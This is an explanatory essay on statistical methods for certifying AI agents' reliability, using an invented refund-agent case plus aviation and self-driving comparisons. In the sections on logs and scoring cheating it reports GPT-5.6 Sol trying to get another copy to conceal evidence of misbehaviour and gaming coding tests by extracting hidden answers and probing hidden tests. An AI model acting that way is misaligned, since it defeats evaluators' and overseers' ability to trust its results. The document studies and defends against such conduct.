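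Both corrections require the audited cases. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) warn in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* that labels from language models can produce substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals even when most of the labels are right. They add that statistical methods for removing the bias need at least a small set of true labels.

### When nobody can observe the right answer

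Some work has no true labels. Suppose an agent redesigns the retailer's refund page to reduce the number of customers who give up halfway. The retailer can never directly observe whether a change lowers the average rate at which customers give up. It can only estimate the effect from noisy experiments in which some customers see the old page and others see the new one.

Cho and colleagues show how to bound the share of an agent's decisions that were correct in such cases. Their method uses e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from data, that averages at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true. It works like the payout of a one-euro bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to make money, so a large payout is evidence that it is false. Each of the agent's decisions gets two e-values, one testing the hypothesis that the decision was correct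 and the other testing the hypothesis that it was incorrect.

The simplest version subtracts each decision's first e-value from 2, replaces any negative result with zero, and averages the results to get an upper limit on the share of correct decisions. A correct decision's expected e-value is at most 1, so its expected result is at least 1, and an incorrect decision's result is at least zero. The expected average is therefore at least the true share of correct decisions. If three of ten changes had e-values of 2 or more and the other seven had e-values of exactly 1, the upper limit would be 70%.

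An e-value of 1 means the data favour neither answer. Such a decision counts as correct in the upper limit and as incorrect in the lower limit, which comes from a mirror-image calculation with the other set of e-values. If none of the experiments were informative, the limits would be 0% and 100%.

These limits hold on average over many repetitions. To find a range with 90% confidence, the method rules out every possible combination of correct and incorrect decisions against which the combined evidence reaches 10. The remaining combinations give the range.

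The method makes four assumptions. The agent must make at least one decision, and the expected number of decisions must be finite. The process must eventually end. The weights that define the agent's overall score must be nonnegative and have a finite expected total. The fourth and most demanding assumption is that the e-values are valid, meaning that at every step, given everything that has happened so far, each one averages at most 1 when its hypothesis is true. This assumption would fail if the agent could edit the measurements or choose which customers saw the new page.

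The method allows the agent to react to earlier results, though such reactions can invalidate other calculations. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes a good change, an experiment wrongly suggests that it did harm, and the agent makes a bad change to repair the supposed harm. A calculation that should have missed the true number of good changes at most 10% of the time missed it 14.5% of the time, while the paper's method missed it 4.5% of the time.

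Cho and colleagues also tried the method on real software. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each proposed up to 50 ways to speed up NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. They timed each change against the previous version on randomly generated networks that the agents had not seen, and stopped when the evidence was strong or after 150 comparisons. When a change had to save at least 5% of the running time to count as correct, the lower limit for Opus was about 15% and the upper limit for Haiku was 11%. This was a single case study, not a general comparison of the models.

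This method suits agents whose work changes an average that people can only estimate, but it requires a well-run experiment for each decision. The refund agent doesn't need it, because an auditor can determine whether a payment was right.

### Who holds the logs

These checks assume that the records are complete and unaltered. If the agent's supplier runs the software and keeps the only logs, the company with the most to gain from a certificate also controls the evidence. The retailer should keep its own copy of the logs, and the agent should have no permission to edit or delete it. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told it about incidents including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour (METR, 2026).

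Linking log entries with hashes is a standard way to make later changes detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, an altered entry 500 will no longer match the hash in entry 501. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the retailer should send the latest one to the certifier each day. The certifier can then detect any change to earlier entries without receiving any customer's details.

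This protects entries already in the log, but it can't reveal that an entry was false from the start or that a request was never logged. To catch missing requests, the web shop can number each one before the agent sees it, so that any missing request leaves a gap in the numbering. The auditor can also compare the log with the bank's statement. A refund on the statement with no matching request would show that the log is incomplete.

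### Records compiled by the developer

Outsiders often can't see the logs and have only the figures a developer chooses to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, called "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined internal records, such as Slack messages, and concluded that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

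Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI work is risky and that there is no standard method. Even with perfect ratings, the index would not measure competence, because it describes how much of the work Claude does, not how often the work is right. By the same standard, the refund agent could "lead" every request and still get half of them wrong.

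Mint reports that a monitor checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. This block rate differs from the agents' error rate because it leaves out bad decisions that the monitor allowed and may include good ones that it blocked. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to check random samples of both allowed and blocked decisions. OpenAI also publishes figures, such as the number of experiments per researcher, and describes its data as relatively easy to measure but hard to interpret.

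An outside reviewer can correct some of this. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the staff's estimates as very weak evidence because one person can work faster without the company speeding up as much, and because the staff had put little effort into the estimates. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) also objected to conclusions from a staff survey because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

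METR sometimes read the same records differently from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers of such a review have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details could help other companies go faster.

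A certifier that works from a developer's records should insist on drawing its own random sample from the raw logs and judging those cases itself. It should also secure the right to publish the result. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

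### How to score cheating

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much a result can depend on one scoring rule. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

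METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same control software. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

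| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that tried to cheat might have been able to do the task properly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

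For a certificate, cheating should count as failure, like the corrupt successes described earlier. Suppose the refund agent had falsely marked exceptions as approved by staff in 20 correct complex refunds, instead of skipping the identity check. Counting the 20 as failures would again lower the success rate from 80% to 70%, while excluding them from the calculation would give 78%.

The rule applies only to cheating that someone detects. In this example, the payment records would look normal, and the auditor would find the problem only by asking staff whether they had approved the exceptions. METR adds that it might worry more if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Auditors should therefore change some of their checks each period and keep the details secret from the agent and its supplier.

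## How many outcomes a certificate needs

In the retailer's checks, 194 of 200 simple refunds and 160 of 200 complex ones were correct (these numbers are also invented). Even if every check was sound, the agent may have been lucky during those twelve weeks, so the certifier needs to work out what success rate these counts support and how many more checks a stronger claim would require.

### Records with no failures

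The calculation is easiest when the agent has made no mistakes. If an agent fails on a share *p* of its tasks, and one outcome has no bearing on the next, it gets *n* tasks in a row right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The certifier wants this probability to be no higher than α, the accepted risk of certifying an agent that doesn't deserve it. The number of successes needed is then

*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*).

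With α at 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence, the formula gives these results:

| Claim | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| The agent fails less than 10% of the time | 29 |
| Less than 5% | 59 |
| Less than 1% | 299 |
| Less than 0.1% | 2,995 |

Kaur (2026) arrives at the same 299 for tests that try to provoke harmful answers, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab. As an approximation, *n* successes without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many checks, so some failures are too rare for this method.

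A short record with no failures proves little about an agent's competence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots, calculates that 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 13.9%, and 50 such trials with a rate of 5.8%.

Requiring a clean record can also fail good agents. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) used the formula to plan audits of AI research agents. To show with 99% confidence that a particular event occurred in less than 5% of runs, the auditors needed 90 runs without it, and they committed to 96 in advance. If the event's true rate were only 1%, there would still be a 62% chance of at least one occurrence in 96 runs, which would keep the audit from reaching its goal.

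### Records with some failures

A fairer rule allows some failures and requires more checks in return. The usual method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities. For the simple refunds, the certifier looks for the success rate *p* at which an agent would get 194 or more of 200 right exactly 5% of the time:

Σ C(200, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*) = 0.05, with *k* running from 194 to 200.

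Here C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* refunds out of 200. The solution is the lower confidence bound, the lowest success rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence.

| Checked completions | Observed success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, 194 of 200 | 97% | 94.2% |
| Complex, 160 of 200 | 80% | 74.8% |

The retailer therefore can't certify that the agent gets at least 95% of its simple completions right, even though 97% of the 200 it checked were right. The agent made six mistakes, and certification with 200 checks allows at most four.

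The example certificate at the start made a weaker claim, that the agent correctly completes at least 90% of the simple requests assigned to it. The agent handed over 20 of those 1,600 requests. The lower bound on the share of assigned requests it completes correctly is about 92%, after allowing for chance in both the hand-offs and the checks. The record therefore supports the certificate, as long as the outcomes are independent.

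A certificate should state whether its bound is one-sided, like those in the table, or two-sided. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether a new version of an agent has become worse, uses a two-sided interval, which divides the 5% risk equally between overestimating and underestimating the success rate. With a two-sided interval, the lower limit for the simple refunds would be 93.6%. Either type is valid if the certifier chooses it in advance.

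The same method gives the number of extra checks each failure requires. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control programs that learn by trial and error, lists the sample sizes needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The last column gives the sample sizes for 95% confidence.

| Failures | Checks needed, 90% confidence | Checks needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 |
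| 1 | 77 | 93 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 |
| 3 | 132 | 153 |

These are minimum sample sizes for issuing the certificate, and a good agent may still fail to earn it. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 97% and the claim is "at least 95%". With 200 checks, the agent would have only about a 28% chance of staying within the limit of four failures. The retailer would need about 650 checks, with up to 23 failures allowed, to give this agent an 80% chance of earning the certificate.

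Before seeing any results, the certifier also has to set the number of checks and the number of failures allowed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certifier who chooses the rule after seeing results has to recalculate its error rate.

### Looking every week

Few companies wait twelve weeks before looking at the results. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a team that watches a reliability dashboard and releases its agent when the number looks good enough. This invalidates a fixed-size test, because the agent gets many chances to pass and needs to pass only once.

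Suppose an agent's true success rate is exactly 90%, and the company wants to certify that it is above 90%. If the company fixes the sample size in advance, the agent would wrongly pass at most 5% of the time. If the company instead recalculates the bound after every check and stops as soon as it exceeds 90%, the agent would pass if it made no mistakes in its first 29 refunds, or at most one in its first 46, or at most two in its first 61, and so on. Over 200 checks, it would wrongly pass about one time in six. The risk of wrongly passing would keep growing with further checks, even though each calculation would be correct.

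The retailer could avoid this by not looking at the results early, but then a bad agent might pay wrong refunds for weeks. A better solution is an anytime-valid test, whose error rate holds however often people look and whenever they stop.

### An anytime-valid test

The test keeps a running score. Suppose the retailer wants to rule out a success rate of 90% or lower, and expects the agent's real rate to be about 97%.

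1. The score starts at 1.
2. After each correct refund, the retailer multiplies the score by 0.97/0.90, or about 1.078.
3. After each wrong refund, it multiplies the score by 0.03/0.10, or 0.3.
4. It issues the certificate if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the accepted risk of 5%.

An agent that makes no mistakes reaches 20 after 40 refunds. Each mistake costs it about 16 more correct refunds.

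The score is an e-value, like those used earlier for the webpage experiments, but the retailer updates it after every check. If the agent's true success rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.97/0.90) + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1, so the score stays the same on average. If the rate is lower, the score tends to fall. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. This is Ville's inequality. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same result to let auditors choose their next test based on earlier results.

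After 194 correct and six wrong simple refunds, the score would be about 1,490, far above 20. After 160 correct and 40 wrong complex refunds, the score would be so close to zero that it could hardly recover.

For the stronger claim of 95%, the multipliers would be 0.97/0.95 and 0.03/0.05, and the simple refunds would give a score of only 2.7. The retailer couldn't issue the certificate yet, but it could keep checking. If the agent's true rate is 97%, the retailer would need about 400 more checks on average. With the fixed-size test, the retailer couldn't keep adding checks to a failed sample until it passed.

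A wrong guess about the agent's true rate makes the test slower but not invalid. The next table assumes a true rate of 97% and a retailer that wants to rule out 90%.

| Rate the retailer expects | Average number of checks needed |
|---|---|
| 92% | About 205 |
| 97% | About 82 |
| 99% | About 128 |
| 99.9% | The score tends to fall |

If the retailer has no good guess, it can keep separate scores for 92%, 97% and 99% and use their average. The average reaches 20 by the time the highest of the three reaches 60, so averaging adds about 30 checks when 97% is right.

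Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their version of the method on 8,000 simulated records of 500 tasks each, all with a success rate exactly at the limit. For each of six ways of setting the multipliers, at most 4.71% of the records ever earned a certificate.

In one of their simulations, an agent earned its certificate after 14 tasks and kept it despite then failing 340 times in a row. This is mathematically correct, because the 5% limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20, whatever happens later. No retailer should keep such an agent at work, so the certificate needs a separate rule for withdrawal.

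### Outcomes that come in groups

The calculations for fixed-size tests assume independent outcomes, but refunds often aren't. A badly worded voucher can cause the same mistake for every customer who uses it, and a fault at the payment provider can spoil a whole afternoon's refunds.

Suppose the *n* checked refunds come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. It is 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if the refunds in each group always succeed or fail together. The record is then worth about

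*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. The divisor is known as the design effect. For 200 refunds in groups of ten, a correlation of only 0.1 gives 200/1.9, or about 105 independent outcomes. At a correlation of 0.5 the record is worth 36, and at 1 it is worth 20, one for each group.

With 105 effective outcomes, the lower bound for simple completions falls from 94.2% to about 93%, and the bound for complex ones falls from 74.8% to about 72.5%. The bound for all assigned simple requests falls to about 90%, which puts the example certificate in doubt.

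Repeating the same task is an especially poor way to build a record. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read the official hazard statements for chemicals from a European Union website. They submitted nine substances ten times to each of three agents and got 267 usable results, which they estimate are equivalent to between nine and 267 independent ones.

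The pattern of failures suggests that the true value is near the bottom of that range. All seven of the Gemini-2.5-Flash agent's failures came from one substance. The weakest agent, which used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed 30 times, but on only three substances. The best, which used GPT-5-mini, never failed. Tunctürk and colleagues' highest estimate of that agent's failure rate was 3.6% when they counted every result separately and 33.5% when they counted each substance once.

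*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for such grouping because treating repeated samples as independent makes results look too precise. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated if they share an operator or a setup. But in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, where a program generated each task separately, the largest design effect they found between successive tasks was only 1.15.

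An anytime-valid test does not remove this problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues say their test needs no independence assumption, but the claim it rules out is that the agent's chance of success on the next task, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the limit. They give an extreme example in which a single coin toss decides whether an agent gets everything right or everything wrong. Its average success rate is 50%, but a test meant to rule out "50% or worse" would certify it half the time. A more realistic agent might do well for a month and badly the next, and the test could certify it based on the good month even if its average success rate over the year did not exceed the limit.

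The retailer should therefore spread its checks over many weeks, vouchers and payment methods. It can estimate ρ from its own record by measuring how much more success rates vary between groups than they would by chance.

### Certificates for several agents working together

Companies often combine agents, for example by having one agent prepare a refund and another review it. Their success or failure rates can be multiplied only if the agents fail independently. If they do, and each is right 90% of the time, a chain in which both must succeed would work 81% of the time, and both agents would fail on 1% of tasks.

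Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the assumption on 18,000 tasks from retail and finance, such as adding up orders and applying a refund policy. In each task, one agent passed its work to another, and an ordinary program scored both. The first agent always used the language model mistral-small-24b. The second agent used the same model in 6,000 tasks, a different model from the same company in another 6,000, and a model from another company in the rest.

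When the two agents used the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 (90.0%) of these. The next table compares this pair's results with those expected from multiplication.

| Result | Predicted by multiplication | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| At least one succeeds | 85.4% | 63.7% |

Multiplying the two agents' rates can therefore be too pessimistic, as it was for a chain, which needs both agents to succeed, or too optimistic, as it is for a backup, which needs only one. Suppose the retailer's agent gets 20% of its complex refunds wrong, and a reviewer misses 20% of wrong refunds. If the two were independent, 4% of the complex refunds would be wrong and get past the reviewer. If the reviewer used the same model and missed 92% of the first agent's mistakes, the same rate at which the second agent failed when the first one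 did, the figure would be 18.4%.

In this experiment, some of the shared failures may have occurred because the second agent received bad work from the first. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran agents side by side, with no contact between them, and the agents' failures again overlapped heavily.

Changing the second agent's model reduced the share of failures that both agents had in common, to 73.6% with the other model from the same company and 79.4% with the model from a different company. The same-company model was weaker and often failed alone, which reduces the overlap, so its lower figure doesn't show that using one company is safer. On a measure that corrects for this, the two alternatives did not differ significantly, and failures were clearly more correlated when both agents used the same model than with either alternative.

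The 90% figure does not hold generally. When the stronger Grok 4.5 was the first agent, both agents failed only 33 of the 113 tasks that at least one of them failed. The study is also a preprint by three authors who describe themselves as independent researchers. They wrote the rules the agents had to follow, the program that scored the agents and the certification software that the paper presents. However, they also registered their main hypotheses in advance, released the code and reported a prediction that failed. The direction of the effect is plausible, but others should repeat the experiment with newer models before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

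Even a vote among different models may not beat the best one. Tunctürk and colleagues combined their three agents' answers by majority vote. The vote failed once in 90 attempts, while the best agent never failed. They tested too few substances to show whether the vote or the best agent is more reliable. They also calculate that if the software that counts the votes failed 5% of the time, the vote would have almost no advantage over the middle agent.

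Without assuming independence, a certifier can still limit the success rate of a chain. If the agents' success rates are *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the chain's rate can't exceed the lowest of them, and it can't be lower than

*p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ − (*m* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. Two agents at 95% and 90% therefore give a chain that works between 85% and 90% of the time. For four agents at 75%, however, the lower limit is zero, which is true but useless.

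Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by also measuring how often pairs and groups of three agents succeed on the same tasks. They then compute the lowest success rate the whole chain could have under any pattern of failures that fits these measurements, allowing for sampling error. On 717 tasks with four agents, using pairs alone gave a lower bound of 24.6%, and adding groups of three raised it to 41.2%.

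All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of those tasks. Treating each task as a single success or failure and applying the binomial method gives a lower bound of about 50%, which is higher than the other two bounds and much simpler to calculate. If the retailer can run the whole chain, it should therefore check the final refunds and certify the chain as one agent. The more complicated bound is useful only when the retailer has measured parts of the chain together but never all of it.

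A certifier should also avoid fitting a standard statistical model to the agents' shared failures. In a case constructed by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the model matched the success rates of single agents and pairs exactly but got the rate for all three together wrong. Its 95% lower bound was correct only 36% of the time with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000, because the extra data made the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

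Retries add another difficulty when a certifier tests each step of a task separately. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study tests meant to show that an agent cannot complete a dangerous task. In their example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that bound for only ten attempts. A certificate built from separate steps should therefore state how many retries it allows and how much progress a failure erases.

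### Telling close competitors apart

Showing that one agent is better than another usually takes more checks than showing that either is good enough, because both success rates are uncertain. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*, the number of independent checks needed for each agent is about

*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

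This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one when the agents are equally good.

| True success rates | Checks needed for each agent |
|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 75% and 80% | About 1,100 |
| 95% and 97% | About 1,500 |
| 96% and 97% | About 5,300 |

*Physical AI* gives the figure in the first row. The refund agent's earlier rival correctly completed 93% of the simple requests assigned to it, compared with an estimated 95.8% for the refund agent. A buyer would need about 1,060 assigned requests from each agent to confirm a difference of that size.

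*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble identifying the best way for an agent to recover from a mistake. In simulations where the best option led by 40 percentage points, the paper's method identified it 97.9% of the time after 128 runs of each option. When the lead was six points, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, even after 512 runs. The method is more conservative than the formula above, so it needs more runs.

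They also show why picking the same winner consistently doesn't establish how often that winner succeeds. Two options that succeed 90% and 80% of the time produce the same pattern of wins and ties as two that succeed 20% and 10% of the time. In one of their experiments with real agents, separate runs agreed on the best option or options 85.4% of the time, but the chosen options worked only 1.4% of the time. The runs agreed because every option had failed, so all of them tied.

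A buyer comparing many agents may also find differences that are due to chance. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. *evalci* adjusts for this by requiring stronger evidence for each pair as the number of comparisons grows.

The buyer can save many checks by giving both agents the same requests, for example by replaying old ones. Only the requests on which the agents differ then help show which is better. If one agent is right 97% of the time and the other 95%, and they differ on 3% of requests, about 590 shared requests would distinguish them as reliably as 1,500 separate requests for each agent. Similar agents tend to fail on the same requests, which makes them easier to compare, though poor backups for each other.

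## Rare and serious failures

So far the refund agent's mistakes have been wrong sums, which the retailer can correct. An agent with access to customers' accounts could do much worse, for example by sending the whole customer database to a stranger. Suppose that none of the 2,000 requests in the invented case led to such a leak, and that the retailer would certainly have noticed one. By the zero-failure formula, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the leak rate is below about 0.15%, or one leak in 670 requests. If a leak cost €1 million, a rate of 0.15% would add €1,500 to the expected cost of every refund.

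The retailer would want leaks to be much rarer than that, perhaps fewer than one in a million requests. Showing this from the agent's record alone would require about three million requests without a leak, or 345 years of work at its present pace. The same twelve weeks can therefore be enough to certify the agent on simple refunds while providing almost no useful evidence about leaks.

### Why longer testing isn't enough

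Designers of aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this requirement as reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with exactly that rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

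In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so no manufacturer could show by testing alone that its software was this reliable.

| Copies tested at once | Expected time until the first failure |
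|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would also be too little evidence to estimate the rate with any precision, so a proper test would take even longer.

Developers normally repair a program after each failure, so they could try to predict its reliability by extrapolating from its improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

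Progress slows because the most frequent faults tend to appear first, and repairing the rarer ones that remain helps less. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testing for nearly 12 times as long increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the original.

Testing works better for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can run a year's worth of inputs in under a minute. Butler and Finelli calculate that the first failure would then be expected after 1.3 years of testing, compared with over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. They warn that someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

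### Self-driving cars

In 2016, the research organisation RAND published a widely cited calculation for self-driving cars, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use as their point of comparison. In 2013, human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, the number of miles without a death needed to rule out a higher rate, with 95% confidence, is

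*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and they would show only that they were no worse than human drivers. If their fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, they would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show that they were safer, and they would have about 43 fatal accidents along the way.

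The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every mile, that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next, and that nobody changes the car. In practice, companies update their cars during testing.

Zhao and colleagues report that the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020, and was driving more each year. Even with no deaths, 20 million miles would rule out only fatality rates above about 14 times the human rate. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, but simulated miles are useful only to the extent that the simulation is realistic.

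An assessor could instead count events that happen more often. If one kind of crash is 100 times as common as a fatal one, the assessor needs only a hundredth of the miles to compare a self-driving car's rate of such crashes with that of human drivers. But a car might rarely bump into anything in a car park and still mishandle the unusual situations in which people die, so a good record on minor crashes doesn't establish a low fatality rate.

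Disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from a test car, are also much more common than serious accidents. Zhao and colleagues argue against using them to measure safety. A nervous driver may take over unnecessarily, while an inattentive one may miss a real danger. As the car improves, its driver may also trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements could fall without the car becoming safer. Even a real long-term improvement doesn't guarantee that the latest update is safe. Similarly, fewer hand-offs would not show that the refund agent had become less likely to leak data.

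### Starting from a prior belief

Assessors usually know something about a system before they see it in operation, since they may have inspected its design or tested its parts. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps, but concluded that it was still not enough to establish very low failure rates for complex software. Strigini later worked with Zhao and colleagues on conservative Bayesian inference, a method for combining this evidence with the operating record.

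An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which gives a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Few assessors could justify one, and when there are no failures in the record, the result depends heavily on the prior. The conservative method requires the assessor to defend a much simpler claim, such as "I am 90% confident that this car's fatality rate is no higher than one hundredth of the human rate." The assessor also states a minimum rate that no car could go below, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Many complete priors fit these two statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim the assessor wants to certify.

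Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence, ε the ambitious target rate, and *p* the higher rate that the certificate has to rule out. If nobody dies in *n* miles, the worst prior allows only two possibilities. It gives a probability of θ to the rate ε, the highest that still meets the target. It gives the remaining 1 − θ to a rate only just above *p*, because a car that narrowly fails the requirement is the hardest bad car to detect. Bayes' rule then gives

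confidence = θ(1 − ε)^*n* / (θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*).

Zhao and colleagues prove that no prior consistent with the assessor's statements gives lower confidence, provided *p* is above ε. If *p* is below ε, no amount of driving without a death can support the claim.

In their main example, *p* is the human fatality rate, ε is a hundredth of it, and θ is 90%. The odds that the car is good enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The record must be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely for the good car as for the bad one, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. The next table gives the formula's results for other starting points.

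| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

"95% confidence" means different things in the two methods. In RAND's calculation, a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing the test. In the conservative method, if the prior claim was justified, the assessor ends up at least 95% sure that the car is no more dangerous than human drivers.

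The last row of the table shows the problem with relying on this method alone. An assessor who starts out 95% confident doesn't need to drive the car at all, so a company could skip the 275 million miles of driving by starting with an optimistic opinion.

Zhao and colleagues reply that other Bayesian methods also depend on a prior, often one chosen for mathematical convenience. Their method at least limits the assumptions to a few that the assessor can state and defend. For example, a car might have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop without using machine learning. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods, and the assessor can look up how often similar systems checked the same way turned out to be free of faults. Zhao and colleagues concede that more research is needed on how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people now want from self-driving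 cars.

I think this reply defends the method, but it doesn't help much with language models. Nobody has a history of similar agents that would justify 90% confidence that a new one leaks data in fewer than one in 100 million requests. Even if the retailer could defend that claim, it would need about 755,000 requests without a leak, which would take 87 years, to rule out a rate of one in a million.

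The savings also disappear after a single death, which raises the theorem's requirement in the main example from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The requirement rises because the assessor's prior allows for a car that would almost never kill anyone, and a death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

These calculations assume that outcomes are independent. An assessor can usually estimate how strongly failures cluster from the failures in the record, but not when the record has none. The assessor then has to include any doubt about independence in the calculation as another prior belief.

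*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that such doubt can have a strange effect. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails on at most one in 100,000 uses, and wants to certify that it fails on at most one in 10,000. The next table applies the paper's model with an invented doubt of 5%, which is the prior probability that successes and failures come in long runs.

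| Tests without a failure | Confidence if outcomes are certainly independent | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 9% |

The right-hand column rises and then falls because a perfect record has two possible explanations. The system may be good, but even a good system with independent failures averaging one in 100,000 uses would almost certainly fail at least once in 500,000. Or the system may be unreliable and the tests unable to reveal it, perhaps because they are all easy or the checker misses failures. In that case the record would stay perfect however long testing continued, so the second explanation eventually becomes more likely than the first.

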